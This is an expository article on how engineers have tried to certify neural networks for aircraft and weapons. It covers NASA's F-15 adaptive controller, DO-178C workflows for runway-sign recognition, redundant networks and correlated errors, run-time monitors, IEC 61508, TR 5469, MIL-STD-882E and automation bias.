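The guide kept white-box testing, in which testers read the code and choose inputs that run every path through it. NASA researchers had divided the network code into modules to make this possible. But Mackall and colleagues were clear that these checks covered the software that ran the network and not its training, so a tester could run every line of that software without learning whether the weights were any good.

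For the weights, they relied on data and mathematics. The number of training examples was to be roughly the number of weights divided by the tolerable error. A network with 1,000 weights and a tolerable error of 1% would therefore need

1,000 ÷ 0.01 = 100,000 examples

Testers then looked for unexpected jumps in the output using a separate set of data points that fell between the training points. They also varied each input slightly to see how much the output changed.

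The guide includes sample requirements for a pre-trained network that had already flown on an experimental aircraft. The network took eight inputs, including speed, altitude and control surface positions. No single aerodynamic value could be wrong by more than 15%, and the average error had to stay below 5%. The requirements also specified that, after training, the weights "shall not change during operational use". The software limited every input to the range covered by the training data. It treated any speed above Mach 1.6 as Mach 1.6, so the network sometimes received the wrong speed. An appendix by Johann Schumann warns that a badly chosen altitude limit could be dangerous for an aircraft flying in Death Valley, which is partly below sea level.

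This network was unusually easy to check. It reproduced values engineers already had from wind tunnels and simulations, so they knew the right answer for every test. Each of its sub-networks had only three to five inputs, compared with thousands for a camera image. Even so, Schumann wrote that no standard methods existed for verifying pre-trained networks.

Mackall and colleagues listed five measures for judging a network: learning time, response time, accuracy, repeatability and robustness to failures. They did not define repeatability, although the term needed explaining for a network that learns in flight.

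### The York criteria

In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York started from the fact that neural networks were already in use in medicine, industry and defence. They cited Paulo Lisboa's 2001 review for the UK Health and Safety Executive, *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*, as an extensive survey of these uses. But they wrote that the networks had only advisory roles, because nobody had yet produced a convincing argument that one was safe.

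They set out what such an argument would have to establish. G1 is the overall goal, and the other four support it.

| Goal | What the developer must show | Suggested support |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The network is acceptably safe for a specified function | Goals G2 to G5 |
| G2 | It has correctly learned the intended function, or a safe part of it | Analysis of its internal structure |
| G3 | Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Limits on what learning may change |
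| G4 | It tolerates faults in its inputs | Detection and suppression of inputs outside the specified set |
| G5 | It does not create hazardous outputs | Monitors or limits on the output |

G3 states that observable behaviour "must be predictable and repeatable". By "repeatable", Kurd and Kelly meant that a network must not lose a correct response when it learns something new. This differs from the determinism that aviation engineers demanded, although the wording is similar. If a network that recognises faults in a pump learns about a new kind of fault and then starts missing an old one, it has failed G3, even if an engineer could replay its whole history and get exactly the same result. A frozen network cannot fail in this way. "Predictable" referred only to the examples the network had learned, not to every input it might meet.

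Kurd and Kelly preferred to argue from evidence about how a particular network behaved rather than from the process used to develop it. They observed that conventional software developers commonly argued from process. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged that a good process could help, for example by reducing programming mistakes.

Kurd and Kelly asked for more than NASA's engineers could provide. The 2002 guide recommended making small changes to the inputs and observing the outputs, but Kurd and Kelly did not consider this enough for G2 because it left the network a black box. They wanted to connect the network's weights to something an engineer could understand. They suggested that building networks from separate modules might make this easier, but they did not carry out the analysis on a real system, so their criteria remained a list of things to prove. York researchers later developed a full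 method for making safety arguments about machine learning.

One of their suggestions was to let the network learn during development "but not whilst deployed", so that later changes could not invalidate the safety argument. They acknowledged that restrictions like this might make the network less useful.

### Learning in flight

The F-15 project could not accept that restriction, because its purpose was to adapt to unforeseen damage. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005), Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues answered one objection by agreeing with another engineer, Santhanam, that learning software is repeatable from the same starting condition. The real difficulties were proving that the learning would settle on a good answer, do so within a few seconds, and not make the aircraft unstable.

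The starting condition was a problem because a learning program may settle on different answers from different starting points, and a pilot may have to switch it on in the middle of a flight. The program may also learn the wrong thing when the aircraft is flying well, because the controls hardly move. It then has little to learn from except random noise in the sensors, and it may start to treat the noise as the effect of the controls.

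The project's later flights used a simpler design. A conventional controller worked out how to move the control surfaces, and an online network learned from the remaining errors and added corrections. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how the team prepared the system for flight. The network ran on one computer with no backup, while the conventional controller ran on four.

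The team first looked for a mathematical proof of stability. Larson and colleagues cite a proof that the errors and the weights would stay within bounds. But Jacklin and colleagues had pointed out that this kind of proof does not show how large the bounds are or how long it takes to reach them, and a pilot needs to know both. Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, reported that the attempt to prove stability this way was "not conclusive".

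So the engineers assumed the network could fail at any moment and set out to show that the aircraft would survive. The worst case was a hardover, a sudden and sustained command to push a control surface as far as it would go. The pilots insisted that disconnecting the network never jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways (1 g is the normal pull of gravity). The engineers also required the loads on the airframe to stay within 80% of what it was designed to bear.

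Their first safeguard was a set of fixed limits. The network could operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, with further limits on quantities such as acceleration and angle. If the aircraft crossed any limit, the flight computers disconnected the network and went back to conventional control. In simulation, the monitor that enforced these limits was too slow. After a hardover that pitched the nose up, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor did not react.

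The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which restricted how far and how fast the network's commands could move. The limiter kept a window around the current command. Inside the window the command could change at any speed, but the window moved slowly. If a command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge, and the limiter slowed it down and signalled the network to stop learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a quarter of a second, or a tenth of a second for pitch commands, the flight computers disconnected the network. In the same nose-up test, acceleration now peaked at about 2.3 g.

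To check the loads, the team inserted a hardover at each half-second of a simulated manoeuvre, one per run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. Without the limiter, some loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit. If a condition went over 80% with the limiter on, the team flew it only if further analysis showed that the simulation's preset stick movements had partly caused the high loads and a rerun with a real pilot's inputs stayed within the limit.

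The network software went through fairly ordinary testing. Engineers wrote a test for each requirement and recorded whether it passed. They also ran the same test case on the original design, the code generated from it and the flight hardware. The hardware results never matched exactly because the aircraft's data connection carried numbers with fewer digits. The team therefore accepted small differences. In one simulator test, some of the network's weights kept growing throughout, but the engineers passed it because the weights were still small and the aircraft flew well.

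During the flights, engineers on the ground watched the weights change on their screens. The flight computers imitated damage, for example by locking one side of the tail in place. In a comparison at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the aircraft responded much as the simulation had predicted. Only the network's yaw signal, which was very small, did not match well. Burken and Larson also reported that the floating limiter had disconnected the network 14 times.

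These results support the simulation and the safeguards more than the network. Schweiger and colleagues later wrote that the system had coped well with abnormal configurations, but a good match with simulation does not show how much the system helped the pilots. The 14 disconnections are also hard to interpret. In simulation, the limiter had sometimes tripped almost at once in the hardest failure cases, where a pilot would most want help. If the tail had really jammed, disconnecting the network would have left the pilot with the controller that the network was meant to improve.

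The engineers never certified the network. They relied instead on a limiter that could override it, because only the limiter could be specified and tested in the usual way. Their caution was consistent with IEC 61508, which advised against using AI for fault correction above the standard's lowest integrity level.

### Why learning stopped at release

Assessors in these years, except the F-15 team, accepted learning as a way to build a system but distrusted it once the system was in service. The regulatory reason, according to Jacklin and colleagues, was that DO-178B required software to behave in the field as it did in testing. A developer can meet that requirement by freezing the weights, at least for the inputs used in testing. The Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines allowed retraining in later years, but by the developers, who would then have a new version to check.

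A frozen network cannot adapt to damage that its developers did not foresee. Jacklin and colleagues noted that an older technique, gain scheduling, already provided some flexibility without learning. Engineers work out several sets of controller settings before the flight, and the computer picks one according to speed and altitude. This works well when engineers can list the conditions in advance, but they are unlikely to include damage such as a broken wing.

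Aviation's standards committees still take the same approach. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the first version of their planned standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples.

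## The view that a frozen network can be certified as ordinary software

Freezing a network's weights prevents it from changing after its tests, and some engineers think this also resolves most of the other objections to certifying it. Once training stops, the aircraft carries a long table of numbers and a short program that multiplies and adds. Daedalean makes camera systems that spot other aircraft, and its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that a locked network is in essence "a deterministic system". A practitioner quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* sees no need to reinvent assurance, because engineers verify a feature by what it does and how it affects safety, "not by its implementation choice".

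Existing rules partly support this view. Under DO-178C, developers of level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, do not have to show that anyone reviewed the source code or measured how much of it the tests ran. If a regulator will approve a conventional program because its requirements are sound and it passes its tests, it is hard to see why the regulator should reject a network with the same evidence.

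Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich worked out this argument in detail with Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center, who had contributed to NASA's 2002 guide.

### Fitting a network into DO-178C

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) considers only networks that finish learning before release. Its main idea comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. Aircraft makers often design control software as a model, a diagram that a computer can simulate. Under DO-331, systems engineers may produce this model and hand it to the software engineers as a finished design.

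Dmitriev and colleagues treat a trained network as such a model. The systems engineers write the requirements and train the network. The software engineers receive its structure and weights, and write code that does the arithmetic. Each part of the project then has a place in DO-178C:

| DO-178C item | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Written requirements for the network, together with the labelled training images |
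| Low-level requirements | The trained model, meaning its structure and weights |
| Source code | Ordinary code that carries out the model's arithmetic |
| Requirements-based tests | Labelled images kept out of training, grouped by the requirement they test |
| Configuration records | The usual version control, extended to the data |

Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the simplest version of the argument, in which the weights are just data for a conventional program. A table of weights looks like a parameter data item, a separate file from which flight software can read settings. However, DO-178C requires the developer to verify "all behavior" that results from the contents of such a file. Engineers can do that for a short configuration table, but Dmitriev and colleagues judged it impossible for a large network.

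Calling the weights low-level requirements helps with certification because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, though it does not make the weights any easier to understand. Developers at that level must check the high-level requirements, test the program against them with normal and abnormal inputs, and confirm that every requirement has a test. They do not have to check the low-level requirements, trace them to the high-level ones, or measure structural coverage. These tasks are a problem for networks because nobody can say which weights implement which requirement, and a single image may be enough to cover every line of the code.

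This is a sound reading of DO-178C, but the omitted checks matter less for a conventional program than for a frozen network. Even if the program's developer never shows a regulator a code review, somebody wrote the code with a purpose in mind and can read it when a test fails, which nobody can do with a table of weights.

### Reading runway signs

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, the three researchers tried out the workflow on a hypothetical system that uses a camera to look for airport signs while an aircraft taxis. They described three versions built around the same network. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot, and they placed it at level D. The second, which they placed at level C, warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if the pilot does not react. The third guides an aircraft that taxis itself, and would need level B or A.

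They built the level D version with YOLOv2, a widely used network for finding objects in pictures. The network takes a 128-by-128-pixel image, draws a box around each sign and classifies the sign as a mandatory instruction or information. Conventional text-recognition software then reads the words. The requirements included processing an image within 100 milliseconds and detecting more than 95% of signs correctly.

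The researchers found no public collection of airport sign images, so they generated about 1,000 with the FlightGear flight simulator and kept 500. They used 275 for training, 75 for tuning and 150 for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from YouTube videos filmed in cockpits. For the abnormal tests, they added dark or hazy scenes and objects that had text on them but were not signs.

The network scored above 99% on the tuning images but did worse on the test images. The researchers traced most of the failures to having too few training examples of a particular condition, or to misplaced boxes in the simulator's labels. They corrected these problems, retrained and tested again until the network passed. It scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

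That result is weaker than it looks. If a network makes no mistakes on 200 independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be good enough for a 95% requirement, but the researchers had used failures on test images to decide what to fix, so the images were no longer a fresh test. They also called their score "precision" but calculated it as correct detections divided by the number of signs present. Most machine learning engineers call this recall, and it does not fall when a network reports a sign that isn't there. Only the abnormal tests penalised that mistake.

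Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a developer can meet every level D objective this way. Their case rested partly on argument, because they ran the network on a PC and left the checks on flight hardware to conventional methods. They kept the objectives intact by writing a permitted failure rate into the requirements, which aviation's software rules had avoided. Under a 95% requirement, for example, software that misreads one sign in 25 counts as correct.

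### Two networks for level C

At level C, developers must verify and trace low-level requirements and measure coverage. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed using the system's design to make up for missing evidence of this kind. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built an example, described in *Runway Sign Classifier*.

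They ran two different networks side by side and compared the answers. This is an established technique with conventional software. The Airbus A310, for instance, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed for too long. If two dissimilar components must both fail before the system gives a wrong answer, engineers may develop each one to a lower assurance level than the system requires. Two level D networks could therefore support a level C function.

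The researchers kept the YOLOv2 network and added a second, Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions where a sign might be and then classifies them. A different person built it, in a different programming language, and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. A conventional monitor passed on the first network's output only if both networks detected the same class of sign and their boxes overlapped enough. Otherwise it marked the output as invalid.

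Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 additional objectives for level C. They reported that they had met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final code. They justified the other five by the two-network design. Four of those five concern finding unplanned requirements in the weights, tracing the weights to the written requirements, and two kinds of test coverage. The fifth concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control. According to their table, conventional methods could meet this objective, but the team had not tried them.

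When the two networks disagree, the monitor can only withhold an answer. The researchers set the overlap threshold at 0.32, meaning the boxes had to share about a third of the total area they covered. They chose this figure because it kept the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not calculate how many dangerous errors would get through. If one network detects a "do not enter" sign and the other misses it, the system has no valid answer on which to brake, and the pilot is the remaining safeguard.

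### Whether two networks fail separately

The researchers reported how closely the two networks' boxes agreed, but not how often both networks were wrong together. The case for level C depends on that second number. Suppose each network errs once in 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, both err on the same image once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

If instead one error in ten is shared, they err together once in 10,000:

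0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is a hundred times more often, and the second network has reduced the error rate only tenfold.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence on conventional programs in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more, where its output was checked against that of a heavily tested reference program.

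Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests more than one program failed, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. A program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of those tests too. Fewer than one joint failure would be expected by chance for that pair. Other pairs never failed together, and it is hard to see how an engineer could have known beforehand whether a project's two programs would.

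The students made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard, not because they had copied from one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases once the computer rounds the numbers.

Knight and Leveson counted any discrepancy in 241 results as a failure, so two programs that gave different wrong answers on the same input still counted as failing together, although a monitor would catch some of those cases. They limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They wrote that using several versions might still help, but less than calculations that assume independent failures predict. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements.

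The closest comparable measurements on neural networks are less encouraging. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained image classifiers with increasingly different data, structures and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together. For two networks that each have error rate *p* and whose errors have correlation *r*, the chance of a joint error is

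*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.6, this gives about 0.0006, or one joint error in roughly 1,700 images, so a second network would remove only about 40% of the errors.

The figure may not apply to runway signs. Gottschalk and colleagues used small academic collections, including handwritten characters, and called their results preliminary. The correlation could differ for networks that rarely make mistakes, and two networks can be wrong in ways that a monitor would notice. They also tried training networks to err independently, which could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the object, as separate sensors would, worked better, although the errors were still not independent.

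The two runway-sign networks differ in much the same ways as Gottschalk's most diverse pairs, but they share one camera, and their two sets of training images follow the same table of requirements. The system is supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the table lists only distances from 10 to 16 metres. If distant signs are missing from both sets, both networks are likely to be poor at recognising them.

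### How far the approach has got

Dmitriev and colleagues left the self-taxiing version, at level B or A, for future work. Their earlier paper had listed other possible remedies for the gaps above level D, such as measuring which parts of a network the tests activate and watching for unusual activity in flight, but they thought these needed more evaluation. Adding more networks would not close the gaps at the top levels. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, had argued that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. For neural networks, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) still called for work on deriving bounds on shared errors, even for simple models.

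Regulators have not adopted the level D workflow either. According to the abstract of a talk on the case study, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, there was "no recognized means of compliance" for learned systems, even those of low criticality.

The learned component closest to civil approval has been Daedalean's traffic detector, which warns pilots of other aircraft and is meant for level C. Daedalean applied in December 2021 and planned to have the detector certified in 2023, followed in 2024 by a level B system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Warwick later gave the detector's expected date as early 2025 in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. According to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits by June 2025, and the company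 hoped to finish that year.

In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation, and none appears to have been certified by December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that Europe's first AI rules for aviation were still a proposal in September 2026.

In April 2022 the FAA wrote an issue paper for the detector project and EASA wrote a certification review item. Regulators use such documents to settle questions that their published guidance does not answer, so approval of the detector would not show that they accept a frozen network as ordinary software.

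## The view that a learned component should have limited authority

Some engineers try to avoid having to decide whether a network is trustworthy. They accept that it will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system so that its mistakes do little harm. They limit its authority, meaning how much it can do before conventional equipment or a person can stop it. Industrial standards have mostly discouraged developers from giving AI any authority over safety. Aircraft designers have put simple programs in charge of complicated ones, and the US military grades software partly by how much it controls.

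### "Not recommended"

IEC 61508, the industrial standard, has tables of software techniques with a recommendation for each safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition of Part 3, on software, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the techniques for designing a program's architecture. The entry is neutral at SIL 1, the lowest level, and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

The standard still allows a developer to use the technique if the developer explains the choice during safety planning and the safety assessor agrees. But the standard contains no method for checking a trained network, so the developer would have to invent one and persuade the assessor that it was good enough. Choosing another technique is usually easier.

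The entry's wording is also narrow. Read literally, it covers only fault correction, which means working out how to recover when something has failed, as NASA's F-15 network was meant to do. It does not apply to a network that detects people near a robot arm. Engineers have often read it more broadly. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, treats it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1.

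The post gives complexity and non-determinism as its main reasons for the advice. Non-determinism is a weak objection to a frozen network, but the complexity is real. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, is surprisingly favourable to AI. It suggests that AI could support supervision "in a very efficient way", partly because developers might derive its rules directly from the specification. Trained networks have no such rules, so the passage fits the expert systems of the 1980s much better. Engineers were applying a warning written with another technology in mind to neural networks.

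*Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper from the French industrial risk institute Ineris, argues that rewording the entry would not solve the problem because the difficulty lies in the standard's general concepts. It suggests a new safety life cycle, a minimum level of transparency, and new ways to show that a network handles varied inputs.

### What TR 5469 changed

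ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, acknowledged that the established safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

TR 5469 replaces the single entry for AI with a grid that combines the class of technology with its usage level. In Class I, developers can apply the existing standards. In Class II, they cannot fully apply them but can find other methods that give enough confidence. In Class III, nobody knows of such methods. The usage level depends on how the AI could affect safety. At the highest level, AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system. At the lowest, it is separate enough that it cannot interfere with one. A network that is unacceptable at the highest level may therefore be acceptable at the lowest.

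The document also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It expresses caution about learning in service, which moves a system away from its "rigorously tested, ideally deterministic and repeatable behaviour".

As a technical report, TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that this distinction matters less outside the standards world, because courts may treat such a document as evidence of good professional practice. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to include requirements.

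Ladkin's main complaint is about the kind of system TR 5469 describes. In TR 5469, an AI system consists of a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and is ordinary software that developers can check under IEC 61508. Ladkin compares this with adaptive control, as in the F-15, where the network helps determine how the control surfaces move. If that controller is the "algorithm", a wrong command from it could cause a crash, so it is neither ordinary software nor a neutral query tool. Ladkin also notes that TR 5469 does not define "model" or "algorithm" in its list of terms.

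A defender could instead call the controller's weights the model and the code that does the arithmetic the algorithm. This division works for a frozen controller, though all the difficult questions are then about the model. It does not help much with a controller that learns in flight, because the model keeps changing after the checks.

### Run-time monitors

Ladkin argues that in a system like the F-15's, any safeguard has to sit between the learned controller and the machinery it moves. Engineers call this safeguard a run-time monitor. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a steering command, and a switch normally passes the command to the machinery. The monitor, a conventional program, compares the machine's state with limits that engineers have set. If the machine crosses a limit, the switch passes on commands from a simple fallback controller instead.

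ASTM International, an American standards body, published a standard, F3269, for this arrangement in drones in 2017, but the idea is older. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described how the Boeing 777 backed up its sophisticated flight controller with a simpler one based on the 747's. The F-15's limiter and conventional controller worked on the same principle.

This design is attractive for certification because the monitor, switch and fallback can all be short programs with written requirements and readable code. If they can contain every dangerous mistake, developers need much less evidence about the network.

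The monitor has to act while the fallback can still help. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second veers 10 degrees off course, and the fallback is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. The aircraft needs this distance to stop:

10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres

If the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, the aircraft covers another 5 metres first. Over those 30 metres it moves sideways by

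30 × sin 10° ≈ 5.2 metres

The monitor therefore has to trip while the wheels are more than 5 metres from the edge of the pavement. A wider margin would be safer, but it would make the monitor stop more aircraft that were in no danger.

Darren Cofer of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace and colleagues demonstrated the arrangement on a taxiing aircraft in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway's centreline. The team followed the ASTM design, surrounded the network with several different kinds of monitor, and used formal methods to generate critical parts of the conventional software. They reported that the system stayed safe even when the network was defective.

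Taxiing is a favourable case because an aircraft that stops on the ground is usually safe. An aircraft about to land cannot stop, so it needs a fallback that can fly it away from the runway and bring it back, which is much harder to write.

Perception is also hard to monitor. A monitor needs its own estimate of the aircraft's position to detect that the network has misjudged it, and the network would be unnecessary if a conventional program could produce an equally good estimate. A rough estimate may be enough for taxiing. A satellite receiver accurate to a few metres is too crude to steer by, but on a runway 45 metres wide it can show that the aircraft is getting close to the edge.

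Other tasks have no rough version for a monitor to perform. If a network detects obstacles on the runway, for example, a monitor can catch a missed fuel truck only if it can recognise fuel trucks itself.

In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden and the aircraft maker Saab considered a network that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. Far from the airport, the network must not mistake a motorway for a runway, and close to the ground it must not miss an obstacle, even one it cannot identify. They proposed surrounding the network with different monitors for different kinds of error. A monitor could catch the motorway mistake by checking the aircraft's position against a map of runways, but the map would not show an obstacle such as a truck that had just broken down on the runway.

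Some monitors avoid this problem by estimating how uncertain the network is. Forsberg and colleagues cite a comparison by Maximilian Henne and others, in which every method of this kind did better than the network's ordinary confidence scores. The more cautious methods rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones, and no method was best overall. These monitors still let through confident wrong answers, which are the most dangerous kind. Forsberg and colleagues also describe a monitor for errors caused by hardware faults, but it is itself a small neural network, so its developers would have to justify its training too.

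Forsberg and colleagues had built only a small part of their design. They expected a full safety-critical version to be "extremely difficult", both because of the network and because of the monitors needed to make the system deterministic and fail-safe. They concluded that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would be worth the effort.

A safeguard also has to stay switched on. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Ladkin recounts, the car's software detected an obstacle but kept reclassifying it during the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, in favour of its own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact.

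### Grading software by how much it controls

American weapons developers work under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The standard grades software by degree of control instead of probability because the chance that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Most programs serve one application, so engineers have no useful history for them, and software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware".

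Engineers look up the severity and the software's control category in a matrix, which gives a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index sets the "level of rigor", or how much analysis and testing the software needs.

If a network that recognises enemy vehicles in camera images mistakes an ambulance for a tank, people may die, so the severity is catastrophic. The table shows how the index changes as developers give the network less control.

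| Control category | How the weapon uses the network | Index | What developers must analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It selects a target and fires, with no planned way for anyone to step in | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It can fire, but an independent safeguard has time to stop it | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | It proposes a target, a person has to complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
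| 4. Influential | It gives an operator information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | Requirements and architecture |

All four versions also need in-depth safety testing. Moving the network from category 1 to category 4 doesn't make it more accurate, but it frees developers from analysing its design and code, which nobody knows how to do properly for a network.

Advisory software belongs in category 2 rather than category 4, and keeps an index of 1, if an operator must act immediately on what a screen shows to prevent an accident. Category 4 covers only "safety-related" information. The standard's definitions, reproduced in Smith's (2012) briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, apply that term only to accidents of the two milder severities. Under a strict reading, information that could lead to a death can never be in category 4, although the standard's matrix includes an index for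 that combination.

Developers can also leave tasks undone if someone accepts the resulting risk. If they skip work required at index 1, the programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal assessment so that the appropriate authority can accept a high risk. At index 3, the same omission counts as a medium risk. This approach is more flexible than DO-178's fixed list of objectives for each level.

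### Trying the method on learned functions

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) worked out what these rules meant for AI in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, written for the US Navy's weapon safety authority. Index 1 calls for analysis of the code, such as MC/DC testing, which they thought a learned function could probably never pass in full. Until better techniques were invented, they considered it most effective to make the function less important to safety, by reducing either its control or the harm it could do. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, they recommended aiming for category 3, which they regarded as the safest attainable.

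That removes only part of the difficulty, because category 3 still requires analysis of the design. Their open questions include what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a network that even its developer does not fully understand, and their recommendations do not settle this.

Nagy and Sivapragasam developed their approach on an invented system in which two robots walk to the same person and deliver hazardous packages at the same moment. Giving a package to the wrong person counted as a catastrophic accident. One neural network, trained on artificial images, recognised the recipient from the side. Another kept adjusting the robots' speed and direction so that they would arrive together.

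Ordinary hazard analysis still identified dangerous functions, since the severity of an accident and the degree of control do not depend on whether a function is learned. Nagy and Sivapragasam added questions for the developers. Could programmers write conventional code for the job instead? Could a person or conventional equipment check the output? If not, what were the weaknesses of the technique, and did the training data represent the real conditions?

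The paper's most detailed example was a statistical classifier with 17 inputs and five possible answers, much simpler than a neural network and chosen so that the algorithm would not distract from the method. The robot system was unfinished. The paper therefore offers a useful way to question developers, but no evidence that systems designed this way have fewer accidents.

The US Army reached a similar position. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 webinar on Army aviation, Mutuel judged that current safety requirements were probably not suited to AI. Mutuel expected to assess systems ranging from aids for human decisions to machines whose decisions people could override, but not machines that nobody could override.

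Mutuel recommended system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines people and machines together. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each control action could be dangerous. The controller might fail to take it, take it when it is unsafe, take it at the wrong time, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon. Finally, analysts look for causes, including poor training, bad procedures, and broken equipment.

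System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits advisory networks because the dangerous action may be the operator's and can occur without any component failing. When the Army's safety staff applied STPA to plans for future aircraft, they found missing interfaces and generated new test cases. Mutuel still called the approach "not a complete solution". The staff had also started to update their software safety regulation for AI, including the criteria for control and level of rigor.

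The Pentagon has been slower to revise the standard itself, MIL-STD-882E. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that a working group chartered in 2021 first considered replacing it with a non-government standard. The group identified 31 candidates, found only one worth evaluating in full, and rejected that one in December 2022. The department amended MIL-STD-882E in September 2023 to address harm to civilians, not to address AI.

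DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A new edition, 882F, still needed a recommendation from the working group and approval from a second body. Mutuel's slides list AI among the topics planned for 882F. No new edition appears to have come out by December 2026, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in safety rules dated 1 May.

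Training has moved faster than the 2012 standard, which has no AI-specific criticality index or level-of-rigor tasks. In a separate presentation, *Workforce Development*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) described an online course that covers a criticality index for machine learning and the evidence needed to show that developers have completed the level-of-rigor tasks for AI.

### When people defer to the machine

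The main objection to advisory use is that operators may not overrule the network when it is wrong. If an operator accepts every recommendation, the network has as much authority as one that acts alone, but its developers have analyzed it less.

Suppose a network misidentifies one vehicle in 100. An operator who checks every answer and catches 90% of the mistakes reduces the error rate to one in 1,000. If the operator checks only one answer in five, the rate is

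0.01 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.0082

That is about one vehicle in 120, so the operator has made little difference.

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Students helped by a very reliable but imperfect computer did worse at monitoring than those without help. They missed events that the computer did not flag, and followed its bad advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it. The students were not trained operators, but Mosier and colleagues had found similar errors among professional pilots.

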